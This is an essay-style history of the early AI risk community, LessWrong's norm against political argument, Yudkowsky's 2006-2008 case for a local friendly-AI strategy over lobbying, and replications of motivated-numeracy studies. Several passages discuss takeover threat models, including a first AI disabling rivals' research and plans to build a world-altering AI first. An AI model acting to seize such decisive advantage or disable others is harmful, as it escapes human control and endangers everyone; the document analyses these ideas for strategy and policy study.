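# Fears of Politicizing AI Risk and the Rationalist Norm Against Politics

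## The early AI risk community and the forms of politics open to it

From 2000 to about 2014, a small circle of researchers, donors and internet writers argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. They held conferences, wrote papers about this possibility (AI risk), looked for gifted mathematicians, and mostly stayed out of politics. Their main forum, LessWrong, had a custom of avoiding current party politics, which goes back to a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on how political argument damages reasoning. Some of them also feared that AI risk would split Americans by party, as climate change had, once it became a public cause. Many of the same people have since campaigned openly, so this fear can now be checked against what happened.

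### The people and their organizations

Several members of this early AI risk community knew one another from the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technological progress. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, its members included the teenage Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The mood was optimistic, and around 1998 Yudkowsky still wanted to get as fast as possible to the singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence.

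In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute, at first to speed up the development of AI. Within a few years its aim had changed to making AI safe, and in 2013 the nonprofit took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It was tiny when Holden Karnofsky (2011), co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff. They listed four full-time employees on salaries between $36,000 and $80,000, plus a few fellows who received room and board and in some cases $1,500 a month. They put total spending at about $500,000 a year. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show somewhat higher yearly expenses, ranging from about $640,000 to $1.3 million between 2010 and 2014.

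Most of the money came from a few people. The investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 in the year before Karnofsky's interview, between a third and a half of all income. In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an unaffiliated LessWrong reader who had expected many small donors went through the older filings and found that three men, including Thiel, had given $323,000 in 2007. An organization funded this way needs to convince a few wealthy people and can do without a membership. The Singularity Institute's staff did not avoid publicity, though. From 2006 they ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which drew about 1,000 people and coverage in *TIME* and *The New York Times*, according to the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011).

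Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 with more academic standing but hardly more people. In its early years it had three salaried research staff besides the director, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a memoir by one of its researchers (Sandberg 2024). The seed money was a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from James Martin, the largest in Oxford's history at that time according to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom. Martin's school at the university gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. AI was one of several interests. FHI's first big project was on the ethics of human enhancement, and AI became central only after 2009, when a chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on threats to humanity outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first technical AI safety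 researchers in 2011 and 2012.

The rationalists, people who wanted to study and practise better reasoning, gathered around two websites. Overcoming Bias, a group blog written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, started in November 2006. Sandberg treats it as part of FHI's outreach, and Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists Bostrom, Sandberg and Carl Shulman among the early contributors. Shulman was soon writing papers for the Singularity Institute as well. LessWrong, a forum open to anyone, started from Yudkowsky's posts in February 2009, while Hanson kept the older blog. Outside the blogs, Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and wrote two chapters for the book of the same name, which Bostrom co-edited.

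LessWrong was meant from the start to help produce AI safety researchers. *History of Less Wrong*, published on the site, recounts that Yudkowsky had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, so he decided to teach the reasoning skills the research requires until there was a culture that could supply new researchers. Anything that drove clever readers away would therefore have lost the Singularity Institute recruits as well as an audience.

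By 2011 the forum had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month, but its core was far smaller. Of the 1,090 people who answered the census reported in *2011 Survey Results*, the organizer could show that 519 had ever posted. Among respondents, 34.5% chose the label liberal, 32.3% libertarian, 26.6% socialist and 2.8% conservative. Because no view had a majority, a quarrel over taxes or elections would have set large parts of the readership against each other. With so few conservatives, few people on the forum could have told the rest how their arguments sounded to half of the American electorate. The readers were also not a ready group of AI campaigners, since 16.5% named AI as the catastrophe they feared most, slightly fewer than named an engineered pandemic.

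The Singularity Institute and its allies feared what could follow from building a machine that designs AI better than people can. Such a machine could improve itself, the improved version could do so again, and this loop, which they called an "intelligence explosion", might soon produce something vastly more intelligent than any human. They thought the benefits would be immense if its goals were stable and good for people ("friendly AI"), but that an unfriendly one could end humanity. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that their mission was to see friendly AI arrive first. They thought almost nobody else was working on it, and in 2011 the institute described itself as the only organization dedicated to the problem, a claim that holds only because FHI spread its few researchers over many risks. Karnofsky accepted that unfriendly AI threatened human survival, but he thought the neglect gave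 an outsider reason to doubt the institute's team and approach, since the people best placed to judge its arguments mostly ignored them. The staff answered by naming Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area asking for a good rebuttal without getting one. This might encourage a donor looking for overlooked causes, but a legislator would have wanted to know why the experts were silent.

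### Five activities under one word

"Politics" covers several activities, and members of the early AI risk community could have taken up any of them without the others. One is arguing about party questions, such as whether taxes should rise or who deserves to win an election. This needs no organization or money, and on internet forums it tends to start without anyone planning it. Another is briefing officials, in which a researcher explains a risk to a minister, a civil servant or a parliamentary committee without asking the public to do anything. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord of FHI did this in 2014 with a paper in the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser.

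Lobbying for a law goes further, since the lobbyist wants a particular vote on a specific text. It requires a draft, contacts and enough staff to follow a bill for months. Building alliances with activists means joint work with groups that have their own grievances, such as jobs, surveillance or the power of large companies. The alliance gains these groups' supporters but also their opponents. A public campaign addresses the general public through protests, advertisements, open letters and the mass media. The best-known early example in this field came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Tallinn, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their strongest systems for at least six months.

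Briefing officials is a form of private persuasion, like the conversations that the Singularity Institute's staff were already having with donors and researchers. The aim in both is to convince decision-makers one at a time, out of public view. Lobbying, alliances and campaigns are public advocacy.

A norm against party argument leaves the other four activities open. The worry behind the norm is that defending a side harms people's judgment, and nobody has to take a side on abortion or the budget to tell a civil servant about AI risk. A hospital can ask its doctors to keep party politics off the wards and still lobby for a vaccination law. This distinction matters for the rest of this history because it is easy to move from the claim that the community did not discuss politics to the claim that its views on discussing politics kept it from engaging in politics.

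The norm could still have had effects beyond what its wording covered. A forum that discourages political talk will attract people who dislike politics and few who know how a bill becomes law. In the 2012 census, some respondents answered the question about their political views by telling the organizer that politics was stupid. Lobbying also means working with party politicians, who bring their views on other issues, and someone trained to avoid party questions may find that distasteful. These effects are plausible, but judging their size requires evidence, and there are also more mundane explanations. Four salaried employees cannot run a lobbying operation and a research programme at once. American tax law bars charities like the Singularity Institute from backing candidates, though it allows them some lobbying. A lobbyist for AI safety in 2008 would also have had no bill to support and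 few scientists to call as witnesses.

FHI offers a rough comparison, because its researchers wrote for the same blog and worried about the same catastrophe but answered to a funder with different expectations. Martin's school pressed its institutes to say how their research could change the world and was ready to pay for outreach to policymakers. Sandberg says FHI's ethos was to approach officials, entrepreneurs and the public once an idea was ready. If people so close to the rationalists could brief a government, distaste for party argument cannot by itself have kept anyone away from officials. The comparison is limited, though, because briefing is the political activity closest to ordinary academic life and, by Sandberg's account, FHI's policy work grew large only in the years just before the pandemic.

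The fear of a partisan split applies to different forms of politics than the forum's norm does. It is a fairly strong reason to avoid mass campaigns and allies whom the public already places on the left or the right, but no reason to avoid a private talk with a civil servant. A person could have this fear without sharing the forum's norm, or share the norm without the fear. For example, someone could think party arguments waste a good mind and still expect a public campaign to go well.

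### Politicization and partisan polarization

Politicization is the process by which a question becomes the subject of organized political conflict, as groups form around it, spend money on it and fight over votes. Partisan polarization means that party membership predicts a person's view on a question. A simple measure is the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who hold that view. A question can be the subject of intense political conflict even when that gap is close to zero.

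State regulation of AI was one of the most politicized technology policy questions of 2025, but party predicted almost nothing about how senators voted on it. That summer, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, and his allies tried to get a moratorium through Congress that would have penalized states for regulating the technology. According to Justen, the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul and the populist commentator Steve Bannon opposed it alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Because each party had roughly fifty senators, the single dissenting vote meant that the parties' voting rates differed by only about two percentage points.

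One roll-call vote is weak evidence about the country. Senators often join the winning side once they see that a measure will fail, and this vote was about states' power over AI in general, with extinction at most a background concern. The conflict continued in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws with Sacks standing next to him, and Bannon publicly attacked it. That dispute was within the Republican party rather than between the parties.

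Trying to pass a law involves some politicization, because any bill that would change anything has opponents. Polarization is more harmful, because once people identify a view with one party, members of the other have a motive to reject it whatever the evidence, and a law then depends on who won the last election. If politicization always led to polarization, public campaigns on AI risk would tend to undermine themselves, and staying quiet would have been a sound strategy. But if it does so only under certain conditions, the early community may have given up years of possible influence to avoid a danger it could have managed.

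What did the early AI risk community fear from public attention, and on what evidence? What did the norm on LessWrong require of those who accepted it? Did the norm change how they dealt with officials, activists and laws, or would any group of that size, with so little money and expert support, have behaved much the same? Have Americans' views of AI risk divided by party now that AI is openly contested in US politics?

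## Why the first strategy did without a political movement

Eliezer Yudkowsky had a strategic reason for doing without a political movement before he published his essay on how politics damages reasoning. He gave it in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). He emailed an early version to several mailing lists on 4 June 2006 under the heading *Two draft papers*, and his draft of 31 August 2006 already contains the argument about strategy. The essay on politics came out in February 2007, so it cannot have produced the strategy, but a dislike of politics that he already had could still have shaped both.

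His distrust of legislation was older still. In 2001 he wrote that if anyone got Congress to regulate AI, he would expect the final rules to be "completely unworkable". Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin quoted the line against him in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). In its tax filings for 2000 to 2006, the Singularity Institute (SIAI) gave its purpose as creating a friendly, self-improving AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That was work for a laboratory, and a political campaign could contribute little to it except money.

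### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

In the chapter, Yudkowsky sorts plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy requires enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a specific task. A majoritarian strategy requires most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the United Nations, to behave in a certain way. A unanimous strategy fails catastrophically if a single person or small group defects. He calls unanimous strategies unworkable and says that people propose them anyway.

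Yudkowsky takes majoritarian strategies more seriously, but only for people who can spend decades on them. They have to build a movement from its first members into a recognized force in public policy, and then defeat the factions that oppose it. Success also depends partly on luck, the public's willingness to listen, and events outside the campaigners' control. He warns that history books focus on the movements that had an impact, though far more had none. He writes that people unwilling to devote their whole lives to such a cause should not bother, and that even one whole life will not be enough.

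Yudkowsky grants that raising $100 million is hard and that a global political change is not impossible, but he thinks the money is vastly easier to get. "Hard" was an understatement for the Singularity Institute, which would have needed about 200 years to spend $100 million at the rate its staff reported in 2011. The comparison is also lopsided, because by his own definition a majority in one national legislature is enough for a majoritarian strategy, and a national law takes much less effort than a global political change. And the money would pay for an attempt at friendly AI, with no guarantee of success. He was right, though, that a single donor could give the institute a research budget while no donor could give it a majority, which mattered to a tiny group with rich friends.

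### What the first powerful AI could do

According to Yudkowsky, the kind of strategy that suits AI depends on how much harm the first powerful AI could do by itself and how well friendly AIs could hold off unfriendly ones. He considers four combinations of these two factors.

| Could one powerful AI cause a catastrophe? | What could friendly AIs do? | Strategy that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The first one could not | A friendly majority protects people from a few unfriendly AIs | Majoritarian |
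| The first one could not | A single friendly AI, helped by human institutions, holds off any number of unfriendly ones | Local and easy |
| The first one could | If the first is friendly, it prevents or defeats hostile ones | Local and extremely difficult |
| Yes, in spite of friendly AIs | Nothing that stops researchers from building one AI after another | Unanimous, hence hopeless |

If it is enough for most AIs to be friendly, AI resembles the world before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could cause only limited damage. Yudkowsky accepts that legislation could then help, for example by requiring researchers to publish their plans for keeping AI friendly or by penalizing those whose systems cause damage. Some mistakes would get through, but they would be tolerable.

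He thought it more likely that the first AI to cross some threshold of intelligence would decide the outcome for everyone, which he called a first-mover effect. In one of his examples, an AI solves protein folding three days before a rival and builds molecular machines six hours before it, a lead long enough to disable the rival's research. Under these conditions, a law that most developers obey is not enough, since a developer who ignores it may finish first. A careful team can secure a good outcome without such a law if it finishes first. It has to get friendly AI right only "in one place and one time", but on the first try and before anyone builds AI to a lower standard.

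The argument depends on a sharp jump in ability, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect one. Human ancestors became dramatically more effective even though the pressure of natural selection stayed roughly steady. An AI might also take over much more hardware once it was competent enough. His most precise reason concerns self-improvement. If each improvement triggers 0.9994 further ones on average, a single improvement leads to about 1,667 in total and the process dies out. If the average is 1.0006, the process keeps growing. A tiny difference in ability could therefore separate a useful research tool from runaway growth. The arithmetic is sound but assumes the ratio stays constant, and each improvement might well be harder to find than the last.

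Yudkowsky admitted he had no precise calculation and based his choice partly on the consequences of being wrong. Plans that assume slow progress fail catastrophically if a sharp jump comes, but a design that stays friendly under extreme conditions should also stay friendly under mild ones, much as a bridge built for trucks can carry cars. If no sharp jump came, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs friendly.

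### A safety law and 100 developers

How well a safety law works depends heavily on how much harm one defector can do. Suppose a law covers 100 developers and each independently complies with probability 0.99. The chance that none defects is 0.99^100, or about 37%. On average one developer defects, and there is a 98% chance that no more than three do.

If each defector causes an accident costing a billion dollars, this law works well. Assuming all 100 developers would have been careless without it, it cuts the expected damage from $100 billion to $1 billion, and courts and insurers can deal with the rest. But if one defector is enough to end humanity, the same law leaves a 63% chance of extinction. Reducing that to 5% would require each developer to comply with a probability of about 0.9995. The risk also grows over time, because developers have to comply again with every new generation of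 systems. Yudkowsky compares a world in which no AI can prevent the next one to dealing cards from a deck in which the ace of clubs eventually turns up.

Even so, a drop from near-certain extinction to 63% would be an enormous gain if nobody had a better plan. A careful team is the better plan only if it is more likely to finish first with a friendly AI than the law is to pass and hold. Yudkowsky did not estimate any of these probabilities. The two plans are also compatible, since a law that delays careless developers gives the careful team more time.

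Yudkowsky left some room for delay. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, because one group can do it alone. Slowing a dangerous technology is a difficult majoritarian strategy, because it works only if most of the people contributing to progress hold back. Halting it tends to require unanimity, since a single remaining developer can complete it. He advised people to ask how far they could realistically change the order in which technologies arrive. For instance, he wanted friendly AI before nanotechnology, because a friendly AI could help control nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help make AI friendly. On this ranking, slowing AI comes well behind technical research, a priority that Katja Grace later challenged in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

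### Objections to the premises

Hibbard had a different picture of who would build AI. He expected the most powerful systems to run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organizations, with companies designing their AIs to seek profit and governments designing theirs to seek political or military power. He thought researchers with better intentions would publish their ideas, sell them or lose them to the state. In his view, only a strong public movement could force these organizations to protect everyone's interests, by getting governments to regulate AI and set up an agency to monitor its development. He had already argued for public control of machine design in *Public Education and Control* (2002), and he called for a broad political movement in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005). Yudkowsky thanks Hibbard in the chapter for comments and criticism, so he very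 probably knew the case for a movement when he decided against one.

According to Hibbard, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that a key point in their dispute was how quickly the singularity would develop. Goertzel doubted it would be sudden. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument that an AI without a provably friendly design would probably take off fast. Hanson argued at length against a sudden, local takeoff in exchanges that MIRI published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky replied in *What I Think, If Not Why* that a well-designed mind would need much less data and computation than a human, and could learn from a few programmers acting as teachers and later from a large store of digital data.

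The systems that did arrive needed enormous amounts of both. They improved very quickly up to December 2026, but the gains came from a succession of models by rival companies, and no single AI shut the others out. This counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a small team with an efficient design, but it does not rule out a sharp jump later, once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.

The high cost of training also changes the defector calculation by limiting the number of developers. In 2025 and 2026 only a handful of companies could train the strongest models, in data centres that cost billions of dollars, much as Hibbard had predicted. With five developers instead of 100, each complying with probability 0.99, the chance that none defects rises to 95%, and inspectors can watch five companies more easily than 100. Governments can also influence who owns enough computing power to build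 a dangerous AI, even if nature determines how much is required and, as Yudkowsky had argued, whether a single defector can cause a catastrophe.

The small number of companies offers only limited reassurance. If competition lowered each company's probability of compliance to 90% and the companies decided independently, the chance that all five complied would be only 59%. But their decisions would not be independent, because one company's breach gives the others a reason to do the same. The number of possible defectors may also grow as computing gets cheaper. Yudkowsky joked in the chapter that the minimum IQ required to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months.

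Wei Dai, who had argued with Yudkowsky about strategy years before, reopened the debate in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, and one point at issue was whether AI development would stay concentrated among a few developers. Dai thinks the plan to build a world-altering friendly AI was bad. He would have preferred to increase the number of exceptionally gifted people, through embryo selection for example, while trying to delay major AI projects until they grew up. Steven Byrnes, by his own account partly as devil's advocate, replied that superintelligence depends more on ideas than on computing and that somebody will eventually build it. On that view, today's small number of developers only gives governments a chance to buy time. He added that more geniuses would speed up dangerous AI as well as safe AI, and that an international project would probably do no better than MIRI. He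 defended the plan on the grounds that every alternative was worse. Another reply to Dai held that a team can try to solve the problem and refrain from building anything if it fails. This protects the world from that team's mistakes but doesn't stop rivals from carrying on.

Anyone who trusts their own good intentions can also use first-mover reasoning. In a post quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a camp that regards superintelligence as inevitable and therefore wants its own company or country to build it first. When several groups reason this way, each has a motive to cut corners, and a careful team loses the time it needs. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a race between powerful nations to build artificial general intelligence would make catastrophe substantially more likely and undermine technical safety research. A charity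 might not even get to take part, because powerful militaries are unlikely to leave AI research in private hands indefinitely, as *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* points out.

Some on LessWrong wanted wide cooperation without a movement. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* proposed convincing as many AI researchers as possible to think about safety, so that whoever made a breakthrough would handle it carefully. This strategy is majoritarian in Yudkowsky's sense, but it relies on private persuasion and doesn't need voters or legislation. Under a first-mover effect, it has the same weakness as a law, because the researchers who remain unconvinced may finish first.

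People who knew MIRI disagree about how far it followed the local plan. In the discussion of Dai's post, one participant who had spent about a decade around its researchers did not recognize a plan to build such an AI and take over the world with it. Another pointed to a video, online since 2011, in which Yudkowsky argues that someone has to build a friendly AI and that "'Someone' is us." Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that in October 2013 he still described the mission as "just go do it", reasoning that civilization was not dealing with the problem by itself. The chapter had readers, since a later strategy series, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, listed it as core reading. In *The problem of graceful deference*, one researcher recalls working on decision theory in 2016 mainly because Yudkowsky had, and suspects that Yudkowsky's example led the field to overinvest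 in technical research. This is one person's memory, but it suggests how the strategy could have spread among people who had never weighed its premises.

If a movement takes decades to build, a group that waits to see whether AI improves gradually before switching strategies will start decades late. Technical work for the extreme case also helps in milder ones, but it produces no allies, draft laws or experienced lobbyists, and a small early investment in these would have reduced the harm from a late start. MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority only in 2024, more than 17 years after the August draft, as MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports. It switched because its leaders had concluded that technical research would almost certainly be too slow, not because a sharp jump had failed to come. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) adds that the release of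 ChatGPT seemed to have made many groups readier to discuss extinction. By the end of that year MIRI (2024) considered catastrophe extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research, which is very close to the kind of halt that Yudkowsky had called impossible in 2006.

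## The argument that politics damages reasoning

Yudkowsky made his best-known argument about politics in *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, a short essay he posted on Overcoming Bias on 18 February 2007. The essay is about how people think once an argument has sides, not about dangerous AI. He begins by claiming that politics decided which early humans had allies, had children and stayed alive, so people evolved to react to an argument about something like the minimum wage as if losing could get them killed. He offers no evidence for this history, which he considers obvious, but the rest of the essay doesn't depend on it.

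The essay centres on comparing arguments to soldiers. People who know which side they are on feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument that seems to help the enemy, because conceding a point feels like stabbing their own troops in the back. Yudkowsky thinks this happens even to scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work. This behaviour makes political argument a poor source of information, because if nobody on a side may drop a bad argument, listeners learn nothing from its continued use.

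Yudkowsky's main example comes from AI textbooks. Researchers who study nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, wanted a case where two general rules conflict. In the standard one, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. The question is whether he is a pacifist. A Dutch jockey would have worked just as well, since the Dutch tend to be tall and jockeys short. Yudkowsky complains that the Nixon example distracts students from the logic and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. He suspects that whoever chose it could not resist a dig at the other side. He adds in a footnote that he is neither a Republican nor a Democrat.

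The advice Yudkowsky draws from this is narrow. Anyone making a point about science or rationality should avoid contemporary politics if possible, and a point that is political by nature can use Louis XVI and the French Revolution. He calls politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality", but a terrible one for learning or discussing rationality unless everyone in the discussion is already rational. He says he isn't asking people to be apolitical, or even to adopt Wikipedia's neutral point of view. A writer whose subject is an attempt to ban evolution from schools can discuss it, but shouldn't blame the whole Republican Party, since some readers may be Republicans who blame a few rogues. The essay gives no advice about lobbying, elections or meetings with officials.

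### Blues, Greens and a rope

Yudkowsky had introduced the Blues and Greens, his stand-ins for the two parties, in *A Fable of Science and Politics*, dated 23 December 2006 on LessWrong. The original Blues and Greens were fans of rival chariot teams in the Roman Empire who murdered one another in riots. In the fable, a society that has lived underground for generations is also divided into Blues and Greens. Blues want taxes on income and stricter marriage laws, Greens want taxes on sales and easier divorce, and each side has its own doctrine about the colour of the sky, which nobody alive has seen. Then an explorer finds a passage to the surface and sees that the sky is blue.

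Yudkowsky tells the ending six times, with a different explorer each time. Aditya, a Blue, gloats and decides that the truce between the factions is over. Barron, a Green, concludes that the universe has always been evil. Daria, another Green, forces herself to accept the fact and expects to lose her friends. Eddin laughs bitterly at the thought that anyone ever fought over it. Ferris is delighted to learn what colour the sky is and goes exploring. Charles, a Blue professor at a mixed college, fears that people will misread a natural phenomenon and plans to come back the next day to block the passage.

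Charles resembles a researcher who keeps quiet about a danger so that it won't become a partisan issue. He values a peace that took generations to build, and he protects it by keeping what he knows about the sky from everyone else. Yudkowsky names no hero, but a commenter who identified with Daria wrote that "the correct answer is Ferris". Another commenter noted as a drawback that people who settle a disputed question for themselves tend to move on to new ones, which may be why some questions stay in dispute long after the evidence is clear. If everyone who has seen the sky goes exploring, only people who haven't seen it will be left to argue about it underground.

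In March 2007 Yudkowsky applied the comparison with soldiers to policy in *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*. Hanson had proposed shops that could sell products the government bans. Yudkowsky replied that some poor, badly educated mother of five would buy a quack's sulfuric acid drink for her arthritis and die. Readers took this as an argument for regulation, but he meant it only as a prediction. The essay argues that strong evidence on a simple factual question should be mostly on one side because the question has one right answer, but a policy has many consequences, and there is no reason for all of them to favour the same choice. People who see no drawbacks in their own policy are therefore probably treating its drawbacks as enemy soldiers.

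He also warns against splitting the difference between the two most discussed positions, since one policy can be far better than the other. He admires the attitude of someone who admits the mother's death would be horrible and undeserved, but keeps the shops open because a cost-benefit calculation favours it. He can't imagine a politician saying this, but he hopes economists who influence policy might at least think it, so the essay is partly advice to people who already take part in politics. In *Blue or Green on Regulation?*, posted on 15 March, he accepts warnings from both camps: markets can crush people who did nothing to deserve it, and regulators are fallible people with poor incentives. He thinks the sensible response is to decide how much regulation each case needs.

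In *Policy Tug-O-War*, a May 2007 piece about how to change policy, Hanson asks readers to imagine every possible policy as a point in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. Public debate concerns only a few of them, such as the overall tax rate, the abortion rate, or more versus less regulation. He cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who explained 85% of the variation in votes in Congress with a single dimension. Hanson thinks this reflects how people form coalitions and reveals little about which policies work. He compares each popular dimension to a rope in a tug-of-war, which people pull largely to show whose team they are on.

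Hanson advises people who want to improve policy to pull the rope sideways instead, by proposing changes that the two sides aren't fighting over. One more person pulling along the rope hardly moves it, and has little reason to think they are wiser than the thousands pulling the other way. Few people resist a sideways pull or have thought about it, so a careful person has a better chance of finding an improvement. On taxes, for example, Hanson would leave alone the overall rate and the share paid by the rich, and ask whether to tax leisure as well as labour, or even height or beauty. He adds that the reformer needs a secure position and a relevant audience, will find support and attention harder to get, and may look disloyal to both sides.

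This is a recommendation to take a particular kind of political action. Anyone who follows it has to find an audience with influence over policy, propose a change and argue for it. Econlib (2007) reprinted the central passage within the month, and a later post, *Pulling the Rope Sideways*, describes the phrase as a slogan for policy change. Hanson shared Yudkowsky's low opinion of party argument and concluded that reformers should choose better proposals.

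Hanson's advice only partly fits AI risk. He lists "more versus less regulation" as one of the ropes in the political tug-of-war, so many people would have seen a law restricting AI developers as a pull toward the pro-regulation side. A government grant for safety research, or a duty to report accidents, would have been closer to a sideways pull. Hanson also seems too optimistic that sideways pulls will meet little resistance, because resistance depends on whom a policy burdens as well as on party. A tax on height would annoy tall people in both parties, and a reporting duty would annoy the companies that had to report.

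### The same numbers about skin cream and guns

Yudkowsky supported his claims about political thinking with examples, and the best-known experiment on the subject came later. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested 1,111 American adults in April and May 2013 to find out whether people misread evidence on disputed questions because they lack the skill to understand it, or because they use their skill to defend what their group believes. The second explanation is a form of motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence in favour of the conclusion that suits their group or interests.

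Each participant saw one small table of invented results. In some versions it described a trial of a cream for skin rashes, and in others a comparison of cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were the same in every version. Here they are with the headings that make the ban look good:

| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share in which crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
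| With the ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without the ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column, which shows that crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with the ban. Two tempting shortcuts lead to the wrong conclusion that the ban increased crime. One is to look only at the first row, where crime rose in far more cities than it fell. The other is to look only at the first column and compare 223 with 107. The researchers could reverse the correct answer by swapping the headings, without changing any numbers.

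Most people (59%) got the problem wrong. When the table was about the skin cream, people who were better with numbers did better whatever their politics, and 75% of those in the top tenth on a numeracy test answered correctly. When it was about the gun ban, only 57% of the top tenth did. Liberal Democrats tended to do better when the table showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans when it showed that the ban increased crime.

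Surprisingly, the political gap was larger among people who were better with numbers. Among people with low numeracy scores, those who would welcome the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those who would not. Among people with high scores, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues explain this by selective effort. In their account, numerate people stopped at a shortcut's answer if it was welcome, and were wrong like everyone else, but kept working until they found the mistake if it was unwelcome. The 20-point difference between the gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so even the original evidence for this pattern was not overwhelming.

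Kahan and colleagues think reasoning this way often benefits the individual. One voter's opinion about guns or the climate has practically no effect on crime or temperatures, but a voter whose opinion offends friends and colleagues can lose their trust, and sometimes economic opportunities. Each person therefore gains by agreeing with the group, even though society is worse off when everyone does it. The researchers also think very few factual questions become symbols of group membership. Americans do not, for example, divide into camps over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

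On Yudkowsky's evolutionary account, any public dispute about AI laws could set off old instincts that respond to politics as such. If people are instead protecting their standing in a group, as this explanation holds, the damage starts only when a view on AI becomes a sign of group loyalty, like the colour of the sky in the fable. Neither American party had a position on AI risk in 2007, so by this explanation people could have discussed AI laws then with little danger to their judgment.

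### What the replications found

The claim that greater numeracy makes partisans more biased has not held up well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning, but it was no stronger among more numerate people. The Cultural Cognition Project's reply, *Key Insight* (2017), questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, found a similar effect of politics outside the United States, but the most numerate people were no more polarized than the rest.

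The original researchers had argued that such failures might come from small samples of unusual people. To meet that objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population and confirmed with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. They registered their plan in advance, used the original numbers, and extended the test from gun control to health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

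People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their political identity. More numerate people were more accurate, and their advantage was just as large when the answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the less numerate half showed a gap of 19 points and the more numerate half a gap of 2. This is the reverse of the original study's pattern, though the difference between the halves could be due to chance. Stagnaro and colleagues also counted other teams' earlier attempts to replicate the study and found one success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results.

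Their study is the better guide because it was twice the size of the original and covered five issues. It supports Yudkowsky's basic claim, but the effect is smaller than his talk of scientists turning into "slogan-chanting zombies" suggests. Nine points is a real handicap, but it leaves most of a person's judgment intact. Participants interpreted a table alone, with no opponent or audience, so a heated debate might do more harm. More numerate participants were more accurate overall, but across the five issues the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was no narrower for them, so a forum full of skilled reasoners should still expect some bias.

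### Bias or different starting beliefs

A wrong answer about a gun ban can come from prior beliefs about whether bans work, rather than from party loyalty. An engineer whose thermometer shows water boiling at 60 degrees has good reason to suspect the thermometer. Similarly, someone who has read for years that gun bans work has good reason to recheck a table that seems to show the opposite, and less reason to recheck one that agrees. There is a hint of this in the original experiment, where Kahan and colleagues estimated that a person of average views was 26 points more likely to be right when the table showed the ban increasing crime than when it showed the ban reducing it. They had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected such a ban to fail.

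To separate the two explanations, researchers have to ask participants what they believed beforehand. When Stagnaro and colleagues took those beliefs into account, the effect of political identity shrank only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, and agreement with prior beliefs added about 6 points, so both seem to matter. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, got a different result from 1,000 adults recruited online. Numerate participants were more biased than less numerate ones when the researchers sorted people by their prior attitude to gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity. This result deserves less weight because Yu and Opfer registered their plan only after collecting 429 responses, and their participants did about as well as chance.

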